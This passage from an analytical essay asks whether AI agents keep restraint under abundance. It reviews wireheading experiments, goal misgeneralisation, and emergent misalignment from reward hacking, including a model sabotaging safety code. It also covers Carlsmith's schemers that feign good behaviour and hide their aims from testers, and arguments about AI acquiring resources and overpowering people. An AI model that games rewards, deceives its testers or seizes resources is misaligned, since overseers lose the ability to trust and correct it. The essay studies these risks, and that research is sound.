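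The chocolate experiment supports the first reading, because the chocolates lost all their value within minutes and someone responding only to their usefulness would have stopped at about four. The joke experiment complicates this, because asking people one question beforehand removed nearly all the excess. They could evidently work out how much was enough but did not do so unprompted. They may also have been following a rule such as "earn while you can", which makes sense only for goods that keep.

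Researchers could separate the two readings by repeating the chocolate task and letting people keep the leftovers for a month, for a day or not at all. If people earn until they are tired, they should earn the same amount in every version, but if they respond to usefulness, they should earn more when they can keep the chocolates longer. Following the same foragers before and after they acquire freezers or bank accounts would be a more realistic test. Under the second reading, their stores should grow until they cover a bad season and then level off, even if adding more is easy. Researchers would have to check that requests from relatives were not causing the plateau.

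People who save as a precaution should save less when insurance covers the risk. Gruber and Yelowitz (1999) estimated that Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, reduced the wealth of eligible households by about a sixth. Some of that reduction came from rules that denied cover to families with too many assets, so the precautionary part was smaller.

The very rich are the hardest case for the second reading, since they already have more than enough to cover any ordinary misfortune. In *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, Christopher Carroll (2000) argued that standard models of saving for old age and emergencies can't explain how much wealth the richest American households keep. He suggested that they value wealth for its own sake, or for benefits such as power and status. If they want status, no fixed amount would be enough, because status depends on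 having more than others.

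## Artificial agents given a built-in "enough"

People may never have evolved a limit on how much wealth they want, but the designer of an artificial agent can write a limit into its reward. Some AI researchers recommend this as a safety measure, because an agent that always gains from having more may go to extremes to get it. With a limit, the agent gains nothing by exceeding its target. Critics reply that even a modest target leaves room for extremes, because an agent that must have exactly 100 paperclips can always do a little more to make sure that none go missing.

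Two recent experiments addressed the more basic question of whether agents with such a limit behave sensibly in very simple tasks. One trained small programs from scratch, and the other gave instructions to language models.

### A reward with a ceiling

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned more. In the main task, a maze called DoorKey, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square within 640 steps. It earns nearly 1 point for a quick solution, less for a slow one and nothing for failing.

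Metoyer added a satiation reward based on the agent's needs to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Each need ranges from 0 (fully satisfied) to 1, starts at 0.5 and rises slightly with every step. Picking up the key or opening the door lowers the matching need to 0, and each new view lowers the need for new views by 0.1. Drive is the sum of the three squared needs, so it starts at 0.75. As in Keramati and Gutkin's formula, the reward for each step is the fall in drive, which is negative when drive rises.

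This reward has a ceiling. If D₀ is the drive at the start and D₃ is the drive after three steps, then

total reward = (D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + (D₂ − D₃) = D₀ − D₃

Every drive value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, however many steps there are. This is called a telescoping sum. Since drive can't fall below zero, no agent can earn more than the starting drive of 0.75 from satiation. This cancellation also explains why the eater with the faulty sensor earned 36 in total, the same as the eater with the accurate one. Metoyer's agents also give slightly less weight to later rewards. The middle terms therefore don't cancel exactly, but what remains of them is never positive, so the limit still holds.

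### A button that resets the needs

Metoyer then turned an action that normally does nothing into a reset button that sets all three needs to zero. Pressing it is a form of wireheading, in which an agent acts on its own reward signal instead of on what the signal was meant to track. The name refers to wires in the brain, like those in Olds's rats.

But the rats' lever gave the same current at every press, while the button gives reward only for relieving needs that have built up. Suppose each need rises by 1/160 per step. The first press gives a reward of 0.75, and an immediate second press gives none. After 16 steps without relief, each need is back up to 0.1, so drive is 0.03 and a press gives 0.03. The agent lost 0.03 as its needs rose, so its total reward is still 0.75.

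In most earlier studies of wireheading, tampering was the best way to earn the reward, or the reward had no cap. For example, Burda and colleagues (2019) rewarded an agent for encountering things it could not predict. When they added a television whose channel the agent could change, its progress on the real task slowed drastically. A capped reward should be less vulnerable, since the agent has so little to gain by tampering.

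The button had very bad results in practice. Metoyer trained 20 agents in each setting and counted the task as solved if an agent succeeded at least 90% of the time near the end of training. "Rescaling" in the table is a standard step that adjusts the size of the learning signal within each batch of experience.

| Task | Rise in each need per step | Rescaling | Solved with the button | Solved without it |
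|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | on | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | on | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | on | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

In DoorKey as a whole, 2 of 80 runs solved the task with the button, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In KeyCorridor, where the agent has to fetch a ball from behind a locked door, none of the 20 agents with the button succeeded, though Metoyer had predicted that six would.

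The satiation reward itself helped. With rescaling on, 11 of 20 agents solved DoorKey when rewarded only for reaching the goal, and all 20 solved it when Metoyer added the satiation reward with slowly rising needs. With the button added as well, only one agent solved it, so a satisfaction signal that the agent could reset was worse than no signal.

### Why this was a failure of learning

The agents could have earned more by reaching the goal, so their behavior can't be explained as sensibly sticking to an easy source of reward. The ceiling limits an agent that never reaches the goal to 0.75. In DoorKey, the shortest solution typically takes 17 steps. An agent that pressed the button once and then took that route would earn about 0.97 for reaching the goal and at least 0.71 from satiation, or about 1.69 in total.

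Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task and found that the best route always included reaching the goal. In the settings with the button, pressing it once or twice and solving the maze earned at least 1.46, even after discounting later rewards. The trained agents earned about 0.7, less than half of what was available. They kept their needs low and collected 93 to 96% of the satiation reward, but missed the larger reward for the task.

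The agents also did not press the button compulsively. Their choices remained close to random even after two million steps of training. An agent choosing at random among the seven possible actions would press the button on about 14% of steps. These agents pressed it on only 6 to 10% of steps when needs rose slowly, and on 19 to 27% when needs rose faster. They picked up the key in most attempts but opened the door in only 14 to 17%. Olds's rats, by contrast, learned to run through a maze to reach the lever. The agents had low drives but had learned to do very little, so they resemble the rats less than the word "wireheading" suggests.

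Metoyer offers an explanation but did not test it. A random agent presses the button about 91 times in 640 steps, which probably keeps its needs low and earns it most of the satiation reward before it has learned anything. The small, frequent rewards from the button may then outweigh the occasional reward for reaching the goal. Training logs are consistent with this. All but one of the 80 DoorKey agents with the button reached the goal at some point, usually early and by chance. Of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only seven had partly learned the task first.

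If this is right, capping the reward doesn't protect much by itself. The cap limits what an agent can gain by tampering but doesn't guarantee that training will find the better policy. The failure may also depend on the learning method. Metoyer tested only one method and did not vary the setting that encourages an agent to keep trying random actions, even though the agents' near-random behaviour makes that setting an obvious possible cause.

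### Charging for the button

The simplest remedy was to charge for each press. Metoyer tested this in DoorKey, with slowly rising needs and rescaling on.

| Cost per press | Agents that solved the task | Share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

In a simplified version of the maze, Metoyer calculated that the best policy stops using the button once the penalty for each press exceeds about 0.011. A penalty of 0.1 is well above this, so even an agent that planned perfectly would no longer benefit from pressing. Seven of the 20 agents still pressed at least once per attempt at that penalty, but they all learned the task, though more slowly than agents without the button.

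Effort played a similar role in the animal experiments, where mice gave up stimulating their dopamine neurons more readily when the number of presses required kept rising. In both cases, a deterrent outside the satiation mechanism curbed the behavior when the mechanism alone had not. However, Metoyer set the charge knowing exactly which action was the problem, and a designer who knew that could remove the button instead.

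### Failed predictions and unmet needs

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each round of the main experiments. The paper groups them into 23 hypotheses, of which nine failed. At a cost of 0.1, for instance, Metoyer expected 17 of 20 agents to keep pressing and three to solve the task. Another hypothesis was that agents would learn the task and then abandon it for the button, but most never learned it.

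Metoyer expected agents to solve the maze faster if their needs rose again after relief, as hunger might hurry an animal along, but agents whose needs never rose did about as well. The satiation reward therefore seems to have helped by reinforcing steps towards the goal, namely picking up the key and opening the door. The result doesn't support the idea that a recurring need is useful for learning.

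Some agents without the button failed in another way, which Metoyer calls farming. They repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again, because each pick-up relieved the need to grasp. In DoorKey, no agent ended up farming when needs rose by 1/160 per step, but 18 of 20 did when the rate was 1/30. At 1/20, farmers kept their need to grasp fairly low, but their need to open doors stayed at its maximum and their need for new views stayed close to it. They lost between 1.27 and 1.54 points of satiation reward per attempt. Metoyer predicted farming in KeyCorridor too, but almost every agent there eventually stopped, and all of them solved the task.

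Farming shows that giving an agent several needs does not ensure that it will balance them. But in DoorKey, no agents with the satiation reward farmed when Metoyer switched off rescaling, which suggests that farming was more a quirk of the learning procedure than a general tendency of agents with needs.

Metoyer uses hunger only as motivation and states that the paper "makes no claim about evolved or learned rewards". That caution is appropriate because the experimenter chose the numbers that represented the agents' needs, the tests used only two small mazes, and an agent whose needs went unmet just got a lower score. The experiments show that a capped satiation signal can still mislead a learner, but they are not evidence about why rats press levers.

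### Language models with one need or two

Language models already know a lot about eating, budgets and moderation, so they might be expected to stop at "enough" without being trained to. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025; revised February 2026) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini in simple text games lasting 100 steps. At each step, the models saw the current numbers, their latest rewards and the full history of the game.

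In the simplest game about satiation, each model had to keep one internal quantity near a target. At each step, the model chose how many units to consume, and then a random change moved the quantity up or down by a few units. These changes averaged about −1, so consuming roughly one unit per step was enough. The model earned 1 point per unit consumed, but if the quantity was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of the deviation. Supplies were unlimited. Both models mostly kept the quantity close to its target.

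A second game had two such quantities, each with a target of 100. They did not affect each other, so a model could succeed by doing the first task twice. Both models often began well and then drove one quantity far past its target. In the most extreme run, GPT-4o mini consumed larger and larger amounts for the second quantity.

| Step | Units consumed for the second quantity | Distance above target afterwards |
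|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 31 | 15 | 309 |
| 35 | 35 | 418 |
| 47 | 85 | 1,038 |
| 99 | 325 | 10,984 |

At step 99, the model earned 325 points for consumption and lost about 110,000 for overshooting. It finished 10,978 above a target of 100. But it kept the first quantity within 10 units of its target in the steps printed in the paper, so it could still regulate.

This run does not match any of the ways limits failed in the animals. The model received an accurate reading, its target had not moved, and overshooting carried a heavy penalty. The drive formula had this kind of protection, which Tinbergen's scheme lacked. In this run, the penalty had no effect because the model did not act on it.

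### Whether the models were copying themselves

Pihlakas and Kuriakose say that these failures resemble those of runaway optimisers, systems that push one measure up without limit. They suggest that the models may default to treating more as better, or that training may have led them to add up separate goals in a way that favours extremes. They also suggest that long, repetitive games might shift the models' internal state towards more erratic behaviour.

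The models may instead have been copying their own recent actions, an explanation the paper also lists. A language model produces text by continuing what came before, which by the middle of a game includes dozens of its own moves. In the extreme run, the amounts consumed went, with a few interruptions, 15, 20, 25, 30, 35 and later 310, 315, 320, 325, which looks like the continuation of a number sequence. An attempt to maximise the quantity would not explain another run, in which GPT-4o mini was more than 200 units above target and its consumption fell by one unit per step from 10 to 3.

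In another of the study's games, the model harvested potatoes from a stock that held up to 20 and regrew faster when more remained. On the paper's formula, a full stock could supply at least 5 potatoes per step indefinitely. GPT-4o mini let the stock fill up and then, in one run, harvested 2, 3 and 4 potatoes in rotation until the end. This pattern was repetitive but not greedy, and it yielded fewer potatoes than the model could have harvested. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to harvest so much that it slowed regrowth.

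In the other game, the model divided up to 10 units per step between two totals, and each additional unit was worth less as its total grew. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into the first total from step 11 onwards and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. Equal totals would have earned about a third more, even before counting the penalty for imbalance. A hint in the instructions that balance was beneficial improved the results but didn't eliminate the failures. This game can't distinguish a preference for one goal from a habit of repeating "10, 0".

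A fairly simple experiment could help distinguish between the model copying its own past moves and something closer to a drive for more. The current numbers are enough to choose a good move in these games, so researchers could hide the history and show the model only the present state. If the runaways disappeared, copying would be the likely cause, and if they continued, something closer to a drive for more would be more plausible. Researchers could also replace the model's past moves with those of a well-behaved player and see whether the model kept to that pattern.

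*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* gives little idea of how common the failures are. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta ran each game ten times per model but report no aggregate scores. They explain that averages would hide the patterns because each run fails at a different time and on a different quantity. That reason does not rule out a simple count of failed runs. They say that some runs succeeded to the end, but that models usually did not recover once they had gone wrong. Much more capable models have since replaced both of those tested, so the results show that this failure can happen but are weak evidence about current systems.

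### From few keys to many

Neither experiment reproduces the most important feature of the animal cases, which is that limits formed under scarcity before supplies became abundant. Metoyer's agents had the reset button from the start of training, and the language models had unlimited supplies from the first step of the two games about keeping a quantity near its target.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran the closest test in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent in mazes containing keys and locked chests. The agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

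The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys it already owned, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. It then spent the rest of the episode there while chests remained unopened. The researchers conclude that it had learned to collect as many keys as possible and to visit chests sometimes. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues something other than what its training rewarded.

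Keys in this maze are like money or the chocolates in the overearning experiment, because they have no value beyond what the agent can use them for. While keys were scarce, "collect every key" and "collect as many keys as there are chests" produced the same behaviour, so the reward could not favour the second rule. The agent had no satiation signal, and its reward did not directly penalise surplus keys, although collecting them wasted time. The agent therefore failed to learn a limit, whereas Metoyer's agents had one from the start.

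In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured how much exposure to abundance during training would prevent this. Their ordinary mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and their key-rich mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests. They varied the share of key-rich mazes in training and tested the agents only on key-rich mazes. With standard training, agents collected too many keys unless at least about 10% of the training mazes were key-rich.

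The reason is that standard training maximises the average score. If a mistake costs at most 1 point and occurs in one maze out of 100, it lowers the average by no more than 0.01, and a slightly imprecise training process may never correct it. The researchers prove a general version of this. Natural selection has a similar difficulty with surpluses that occurred only rarely, but the 10% figure is specific to this maze and can't be used to estimate how often ancestors would have had to encounter a surplus for selection to correct the mistake.

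They also tried training on regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. If an agent opens one chest in a maze where it could have opened three, its regret is 2, and the program shows it more mazes of that kind. When the program could calculate the best possible score exactly, the most advanced version of this method worked even if only one maze in 100,000 was originally key-rich. When the program had to estimate the best score from the agent's past results, the same version did worse than standard training. If the agent has never done well in key-rich mazes, its past results provide no evidence that it could do better.

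### Other changes in what an agent can get

Abundance can also come from an agent's own growing skill. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) placed an agent in a small world where it earned rewards by chopping down trees. Trees grew back faster when more were standing, and the agent kept learning as it acted. At first it chopped so poorly that about 10 trees were usually standing. As it improved, it cut down nearly all of them, and its reward stayed close to zero for a long time.

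The agent eventually learned to leave the trees alone when six or fewer remained and to chop readily when there were seven or more. Early on, its lack of skill had limited how much it chopped, much as the effort of finding food may have limited how much foragers ate. It learned restraint only after destroying the supply, which was possible because a few trees always grew back. When the researchers set the minimum rate of regrowth to zero, the agent still felled every tree and then had none left to learn from.

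In a second experiment by the same team, an agent collected apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. Agents trained in 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around. In 200-step episodes, they often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained in 100-step episodes had experienced the period without monsters and behaved properly in it. The shields resemble precautionary savings that someone keeps adding to after the danger has passed.

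Other work suggests that agents consume less to excess when they can better sense their own state. *A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning* (2024) compared simulated foragers that could read their own satiety with foragers that could not. Those that could wasted much less of the food they ate and spent more than twice as much time standing still. Waste was highest in the easiest tasks, probably because agents there were less hungry when they found food. The agents trained and performed in the same conditions, so the study does not test a move to abundance.

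Agents do not always eat more readily when there is more food. *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023) took foragers that had evolved together in a simulated world and tested them individually in areas with different amounts of food. The researchers looked at short periods when an agent had food in view, and measured greediness as the share of those periods in which it ate. Some agents were equally greedy everywhere, and others were greedier when food was scarce. The measure records whether an agent ate but not how much, so it cannot show whether any agent stopped eating at a sensible point.

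Groups of language-model agents may even make the opposite mistake and use too little. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, report that groups failed to take full advantage when more became available. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) studies language models that share an energy reserve for 24 rounds, with abundance as a control condition. In its benchmark calculation, even short-sighted users leave an abundant reserve intact, and the reserve runs down only under scarcity. Both studies concern coordination within a group, not whether a single agent can detect when it has enough.

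### The missing test

None of these experiments trains an agent with a satiation reward under scarcity and then offers it abundance. Suppose such a test used the numbers from the drive formula, with a set point of 10 and a starting level of 4 in each episode, and the training world never contained enough food to take the agent past 8. The formula would penalise going past 10, but the agent would never experience that penalty during training. "Eat everything in sight" and "eat until you reach 10" would therefore earn the same reward, and training could produce either rule.

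The experimenter would then fill the world with food and record how much the agent eats before it stops. They would first switch learning off, to test what the agent learned under scarcity, and then switch it on, to measure how quickly the penalty corrects any overeating. They would also train other agents with abundant food in 0.1%, 1%, 10% or all of their episodes. If agents trained only under scarcity overate and those trained with abundance did not, lack of experience would be the likely cause. If both overate, the cause would more likely be the reward or the learning method.

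In a related experiment, an agent would get Metoyer's reset button only after it had mastered the maze. That would be closer to giving an adult rat an electrode, and it would show whether a new source of reward can displace a skill the agent already has. Metoyer's results provide little evidence on this, since few of the agents with the button had learned the task before they failed.

An experimenter can't control everything a language model learned in training, but can control what it has access to during a task. One could give an agent a job that requires about $50 of computing time and randomly assign it a budget of $60 or $60,000. Some runs would start with the small budget and switch to the large one halfway through, and others would have the large one from the start. A third group would receive a new tool for obtaining more money. The main measure would be how much each agent spent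 or acquired beyond what the job required. Hiding the record of earlier moves in half the runs would help to distinguish a tendency to seek more from simple repetition.

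## Whether the human record predicts how AI agents would behave

Since nobody has run that test, people who worry about AI agents with large resources often argue from evolution. The best-known version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares AI training to the natural selection that gave people their tastes. Applied to restraint, the argument has four premises:

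1. Natural selection shaped what people want through cues, such as sweetness, that went with real benefits where people evolved.
2. In a new environment the cues and the benefits came apart, and people kept following the cues.
3. Training shapes what AI agents pursue in a similar way.
4. An agent that gains far greater resources or options has also entered a new environment.

If all four are true, restraint that an agent learned in training may fail once it has much more to work with.

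### Sweet food and flattery

In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why people crave sweet food instead of nutrition. Our ancestors had to eat long before they could understand nutrition. Evolution could more easily connect the taste of sugar to an existing reward system than build a concept of health and connect that. Squirrels likewise hoard nuts, probably without any idea that winter is coming. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that the small gap between what people pursued and what was good for them "turned into a big difference when we had a technological upgrade".

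Yudkowsky had made a related argument about supernormal stimuli in 2007. A candy bar concentrates sugar and fat beyond anything in the ancestral environment, and each maker gains customers by making its bar slightly more tempting than its competitors' bars. Makers have a reason to continue even after the product starts to harm its buyers. People's new environment therefore came from companies searching for whatever best fitted the old cues, not from random change. A capable AI agent could do that search for itself.

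Premises 1 and 2 are well supported, but the food example is more complicated than it sounds. In the hospital trial, people overate ultra-processed food without finding it tastier, but they still stopped eating eventually. The mismatch between the cue and the benefit only delayed the point at which they stopped.

Some critics deny that evolution failed with people. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that humans are an extraordinary success in evolutionary terms because their numbers have grown so fast. This is a fair reply to the claim that human wants no longer serve reproduction, but it has little bearing on satiation, because a species can multiply while many of its members eat more than is good for them.

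Yudkowsky and Soares support premise 3 with the example of chatbots that flatter their users. Developers reward answers that people approve of, and both "help the user" and "make the user say you helped" fit that training. They think models have learned something closer to the second rule, which harms users who are close to psychosis. The example is plausible, but it doesn't depend on evolution. Researchers have also studied the same ambiguity in simpler agents.

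### The coin at the end of the level

The classic demonstration of goal misgeneralisation uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs from left to right, avoids obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. The experiment comes from the same paper by Langosco and colleagues as the maze of keys and chests. The researchers trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still ran and jumped skilfully to the end of the level, often going straight past the coin.

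"Get the coin" and "go to the end" had earned the same reward in every training level, just as the two rules about collecting keys had. When the researchers placed the coin at random in some training levels, agents ran past it less often, and the failures became rarer as the share of such levels rose.

The CoinRun result supports premise 3 without any comparison to animals. It is not evidence of greed, since these agents passed up a reward. The agents that collected useless keys are the closer parallel to overconsumption. Langosco and colleagues trained both sets of agents from scratch as small networks, each on a single game.

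*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) describes related problems in large language models. The researchers further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none.

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, gave an Anthropic model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. Once it learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in other situations, and in one test it tried to sabotage safety research code about 12% of the time. After standard safety training based on chat conversations, it behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training was one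 remedy that worked.

That last result comes closest to premise 4, because good behaviour learned in one kind of situation did not carry over to another. But neither study varied the model's money, computing power or other resources, so neither tested restraint under abundance. Much more capable models have also appeared since.

The studies also count against the broadest form of the argument, which the economist Robin Hanson paraphrases in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* as the claim that training tells us little about what a mind will want outside its training context. Training GPT-4o on flawed code changed how it answered questions about other subjects. What a model learns can carry over very widely, but it is hard to predict which part will.

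### Genomes, brains and training runs

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope rejects the comparison in premise 3. Pope points out that natural selection acts on the genome, which determines how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding. Each brain then learns nearly everything else during its own lifetime. A brain that makes two updates a second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion updates for each generation of selection.

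AI developers directly adjust the system that will do the work, whereas natural selection could act only on instructions for building a learner. The developers' standard method, gradient descent, repeatedly changes a network's internal numbers, called weights, in whatever direction improves its performance.

On Pope's account, hunter-gatherers and modern people are two separate training runs. A modern child eats ice cream, finds it rewarding and learns to want more. That is an ordinary result of rewarding a learner, and it doesn't show what happens when a system finishes training in one environment and then moves to another. The lesson would be to avoid rewarding AI agents for the wrong actions, which may be difficult but is a familiar engineering problem.

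Alex Turner, another AI researcher, made a related argument in *Human Values & Biases Are Inaccessible to the Genome* (2022). Genes can connect a reward to sugar on the tongue because taste receptors develop predictably. They can't easily connect one to the idea of being healthy, because each brain learns that idea and no gene can specify in advance where in the brain it will form. This is partly why selection had to rely on crude cues. A language model has already learned about health and moderation from human text, and developers can reward it for acting on those concepts.

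These objections apply strongly to the comparison between hunter-gatherers and modern people, but less to the adult rats that were raised on chow and then given cheesecake, because each rat learned in one environment before it entered the other. The rats also kept learning from the rich food, so they are a better model for an agent that keeps learning after deployment than for one whose weights are fixed. If nobody checks what the learning agent finds rewarding during deployment, its new environment can retrain it much as a modern diet trains a child.

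Yudkowsky and Soares accept the difference that Pope describes, and they also advise care with biological analogies. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they note that the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, whereas gradient descent can adjust billions or trillions of weights after each batch of text. But they draw a more pessimistic conclusion from this than Pope does. They argue that because the genome is so small, selection favoured simple solutions, and making people truly friendly was simpler than encoding a complete guide to when friendliness is useful. Gradient descent can store a vast number of separate patterns, so a model might behave well in every situation it trained on without any general disposition to do so.

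If that is right, direct training gives developers more control over how an agent behaves in the situations they include, but less assurance about how it behaves in others. Pope's objection makes evolution weaker evidence that trained restraint will fail, but it doesn't show that the restraint will last.

The two sides also disagree about what an analogy can contribute. Pope argues that once we understand why something happened in evolution, and know that the cause is absent from AI development, we should stop citing evolution. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* answers that although most wars kill fewer than a million people, anyone with direct reports from a particular war would use those to estimate its casualties instead. Mechanize,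 which has a stake in the question because it builds training environments for AI agents, complains in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could refute.

Where direct evidence about AI exists, it should count for more than the animal and human cases. There is now plenty of it on flattery and cheating, but very little on restraint under sudden abundance beyond tests in a few small mazes, so the animal and human cases still deserve some weight on that question. They are a reason to test AI agents under sudden abundance, but they don't show what the tests would find.

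### Training on abundance

Developers can give an agent a huge budget in a simulation and retrain it if it misuses the money, before anyone relies on it. They can repeat this cycle many times a year. By contrast, food became abundant for most people within a few generations, too fast for natural selection to respond. The experiments with keys and coins suggest that even a modest share of unusual training examples can correct an agent's behaviour.

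The usual reply is that any training range has limits. Suppose a developer trains an agent on budgets from $10 to $1 million, and the agent never spends more than its task requires. Nothing in training directly tests what it would do with $1 billion, just as nothing in the wild had tested how gulls respond to giant eggs.

An agent might also cross the edge by its own actions. If it starts a business with $1,000 and doubles its money every month, it will have more than $1 million after ten months, although nobody gave it a larger budget. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) calls this auto-induced distribution shift, in which an AI system's own behaviour changes the situations it faces. It distinguishes this from goal misgeneralisation, in which the original and new situations are taken as given. The more capable the agent, the harder it is for developers to list in advance the situations it could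 create.

Training an agent on abundance doesn't guarantee that it will behave well in conditions beyond those covered in training. It may still do so, but there is no evidence yet either way. Developers can limit what the agent can reach until they have tested it in those conditions.

More troublingly, an agent might behave well because it recognises the test. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), considers giving a model a secure computing cluster to use as it likes, which would directly test its behaviour under abundance. This should work well on a model that only wants reward within the current task, because developers can offer that reward for revealing bad behaviour. A schemer, Carlsmith's term for a model that feigns good behaviour to gain power later, might decline the offer because it wants something the cluster can't provide or expects to get far more by waiting.

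Retraining can also backfire. Carlsmith warns that if developers just train away the misconduct they catch, the model may learn to reveal its aims only when it expects no one to find out. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar result in a simulated population of AI models that inherit traits from one another and survive by passing tests. In most cases, deceptive models with high scores took over the population. Only a combination of improving evaluators and adaptive tests raised both the models' fitness and their true value while reducing deception. The simulation assumed that deceptive traits could arise and spread, so it can't show how common they are in real systems.

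### From lost restraint to taking more

Discussions of this subject often treat three claims as one: that an agent's restraint would fail, that this failure would lead the agent to acquire more, and that the excess would be dangerous.

The claim that restraint would fail depends on premises 3 and 4, about how training works and what counts as a new environment. Premises 1 and 2 provide a precedent from another kind of system. The experiments with coins and keys show only that such failures can happen, so they support the "may" in the conclusion but nothing stronger.

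None of the four premises supports the claim that an agent would fail by acquiring more. Even the standard human examples include both excess and shortfall. Hanson's paraphrase lists ice cream, the calorie-free sweetener sucralose and sex with contraception. Ice cream gives people too many of the calories that sweetness once signalled, sucralose gives them none, and contraception leaves them with fewer children. If wants become unpredictable outside training, an agent could equally end up taking too little, like the groups of language models that left resources unused.

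People tend to overeat partly because starving was worse for their ancestors than being fat. Whether AI agents have a similar bias depends on how developers reward them. If an agent fails its task when it runs out of computing time, training will favour taking too much unless the developer penalises it for leftover time.

Heylighen, who studies complex systems at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) that today's AI has no drive to acquire at all. He agrees with part of premise 3, describing reinforcement learning as a more efficient form of the trial and error behind evolution. But he stresses that organisms and AI systems are selected for different things. Organisms must keep taking in resources to stay alive, and they compete for them, so selection gave them a drive to get more. Users choose AI systems for being useful, so Heylighen expects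 the systems to be too eager to please, and cites the same flattery that Yudkowsky and Soares treat as a warning. In *The Resource Frame*, revised in January 2026, the engineer Eric Drexler likewise traces the expectation that AI will compete for resources to our experience of living creatures.

But an agent might acquire resources without any drive to do so, simply because they are useful. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this instrumental convergence: agents with very different final goals would have reason to seek many of the same means, including resources. This supplies the missing premise:

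5. Having more resources helps with almost any goal.

It does not depend on evolution, so *The Selfish Machine* treats it as a separate reply to the claim that AI will lack evolved drives.

Heylighen rejects this premise too. An agent that tried to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider termites, rust, earthquakes, software bugs and endless others, and no computer could work through all the combinations. He adds that language models avoid this problem by choosing plausible next steps. They learned what is plausible from text full of human values, so in his view they would never propose turning people into paperclips.

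The objection works against an agent that calculates everything, but an agent can benefit from a reserve without a complete list of obstacles. People save money because they can't foresee every emergency. Human text also contains plenty of advice on getting rich alongside the advice on moderation, so a model that absorbs human values could also absorb the desire to acquire more.

An agent can also find something useful without wanting unlimited amounts of it. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some preferences are satiable. A diver short of oxygen will fight for it, but few people stockpile it at home. They argue that if an agent has many goals and even one never satiates, it will want all the resources that are left. Even an agent that wants only to paint a car red could always do more to make sure it had succeeded,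 like the earlier agent with 100 paperclips.

How far the agent would go depends on what it gives up for each extra step. Suppose it is 99% sure that the car is red, and each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt.

| Check | Certainty afterwards | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 99.99% | 0.09 |
| 3 | 99.999% | 0.009 |

If each check is as bad for the agent as losing 0.05 percentage points of certainty, it stops after two, but if it loses nothing by checking, it never stops. The argument is therefore strongest for an agent so powerful that it gives up almost nothing to get more resources, and much weaker for one that has to give something up for what it uses. Carlsmith similarly distinguishes a model that might use enormous computing power to recheck its answer to a mathematics problem from one told to make three to five paperclips by five o'clock.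 The second can get over 99% of the possible value without doing anything destructive, provided it isn't arbitrarily powerful.

### When excess is dangerous

An agent can take far too much without hurting anyone. When GPT-4o mini overshot its target by nearly 11,000 units in a text game, the only result was a bad score. The claim that excess is dangerous needs a further premise:

6. The agent is powerful enough to take what people need, or to overcome their attempts to stop it, and doesn't care enough about them to hold back.

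Yudkowsky and Soares defend this premise with a comparison to chimpanzees, which people have endangered mostly without malice, by taking land and wood for other purposes. The comparison illustrates what a large difference in power can do to the weaker side, but it is unrelated to satiation, and the feeding experiments don't support it.

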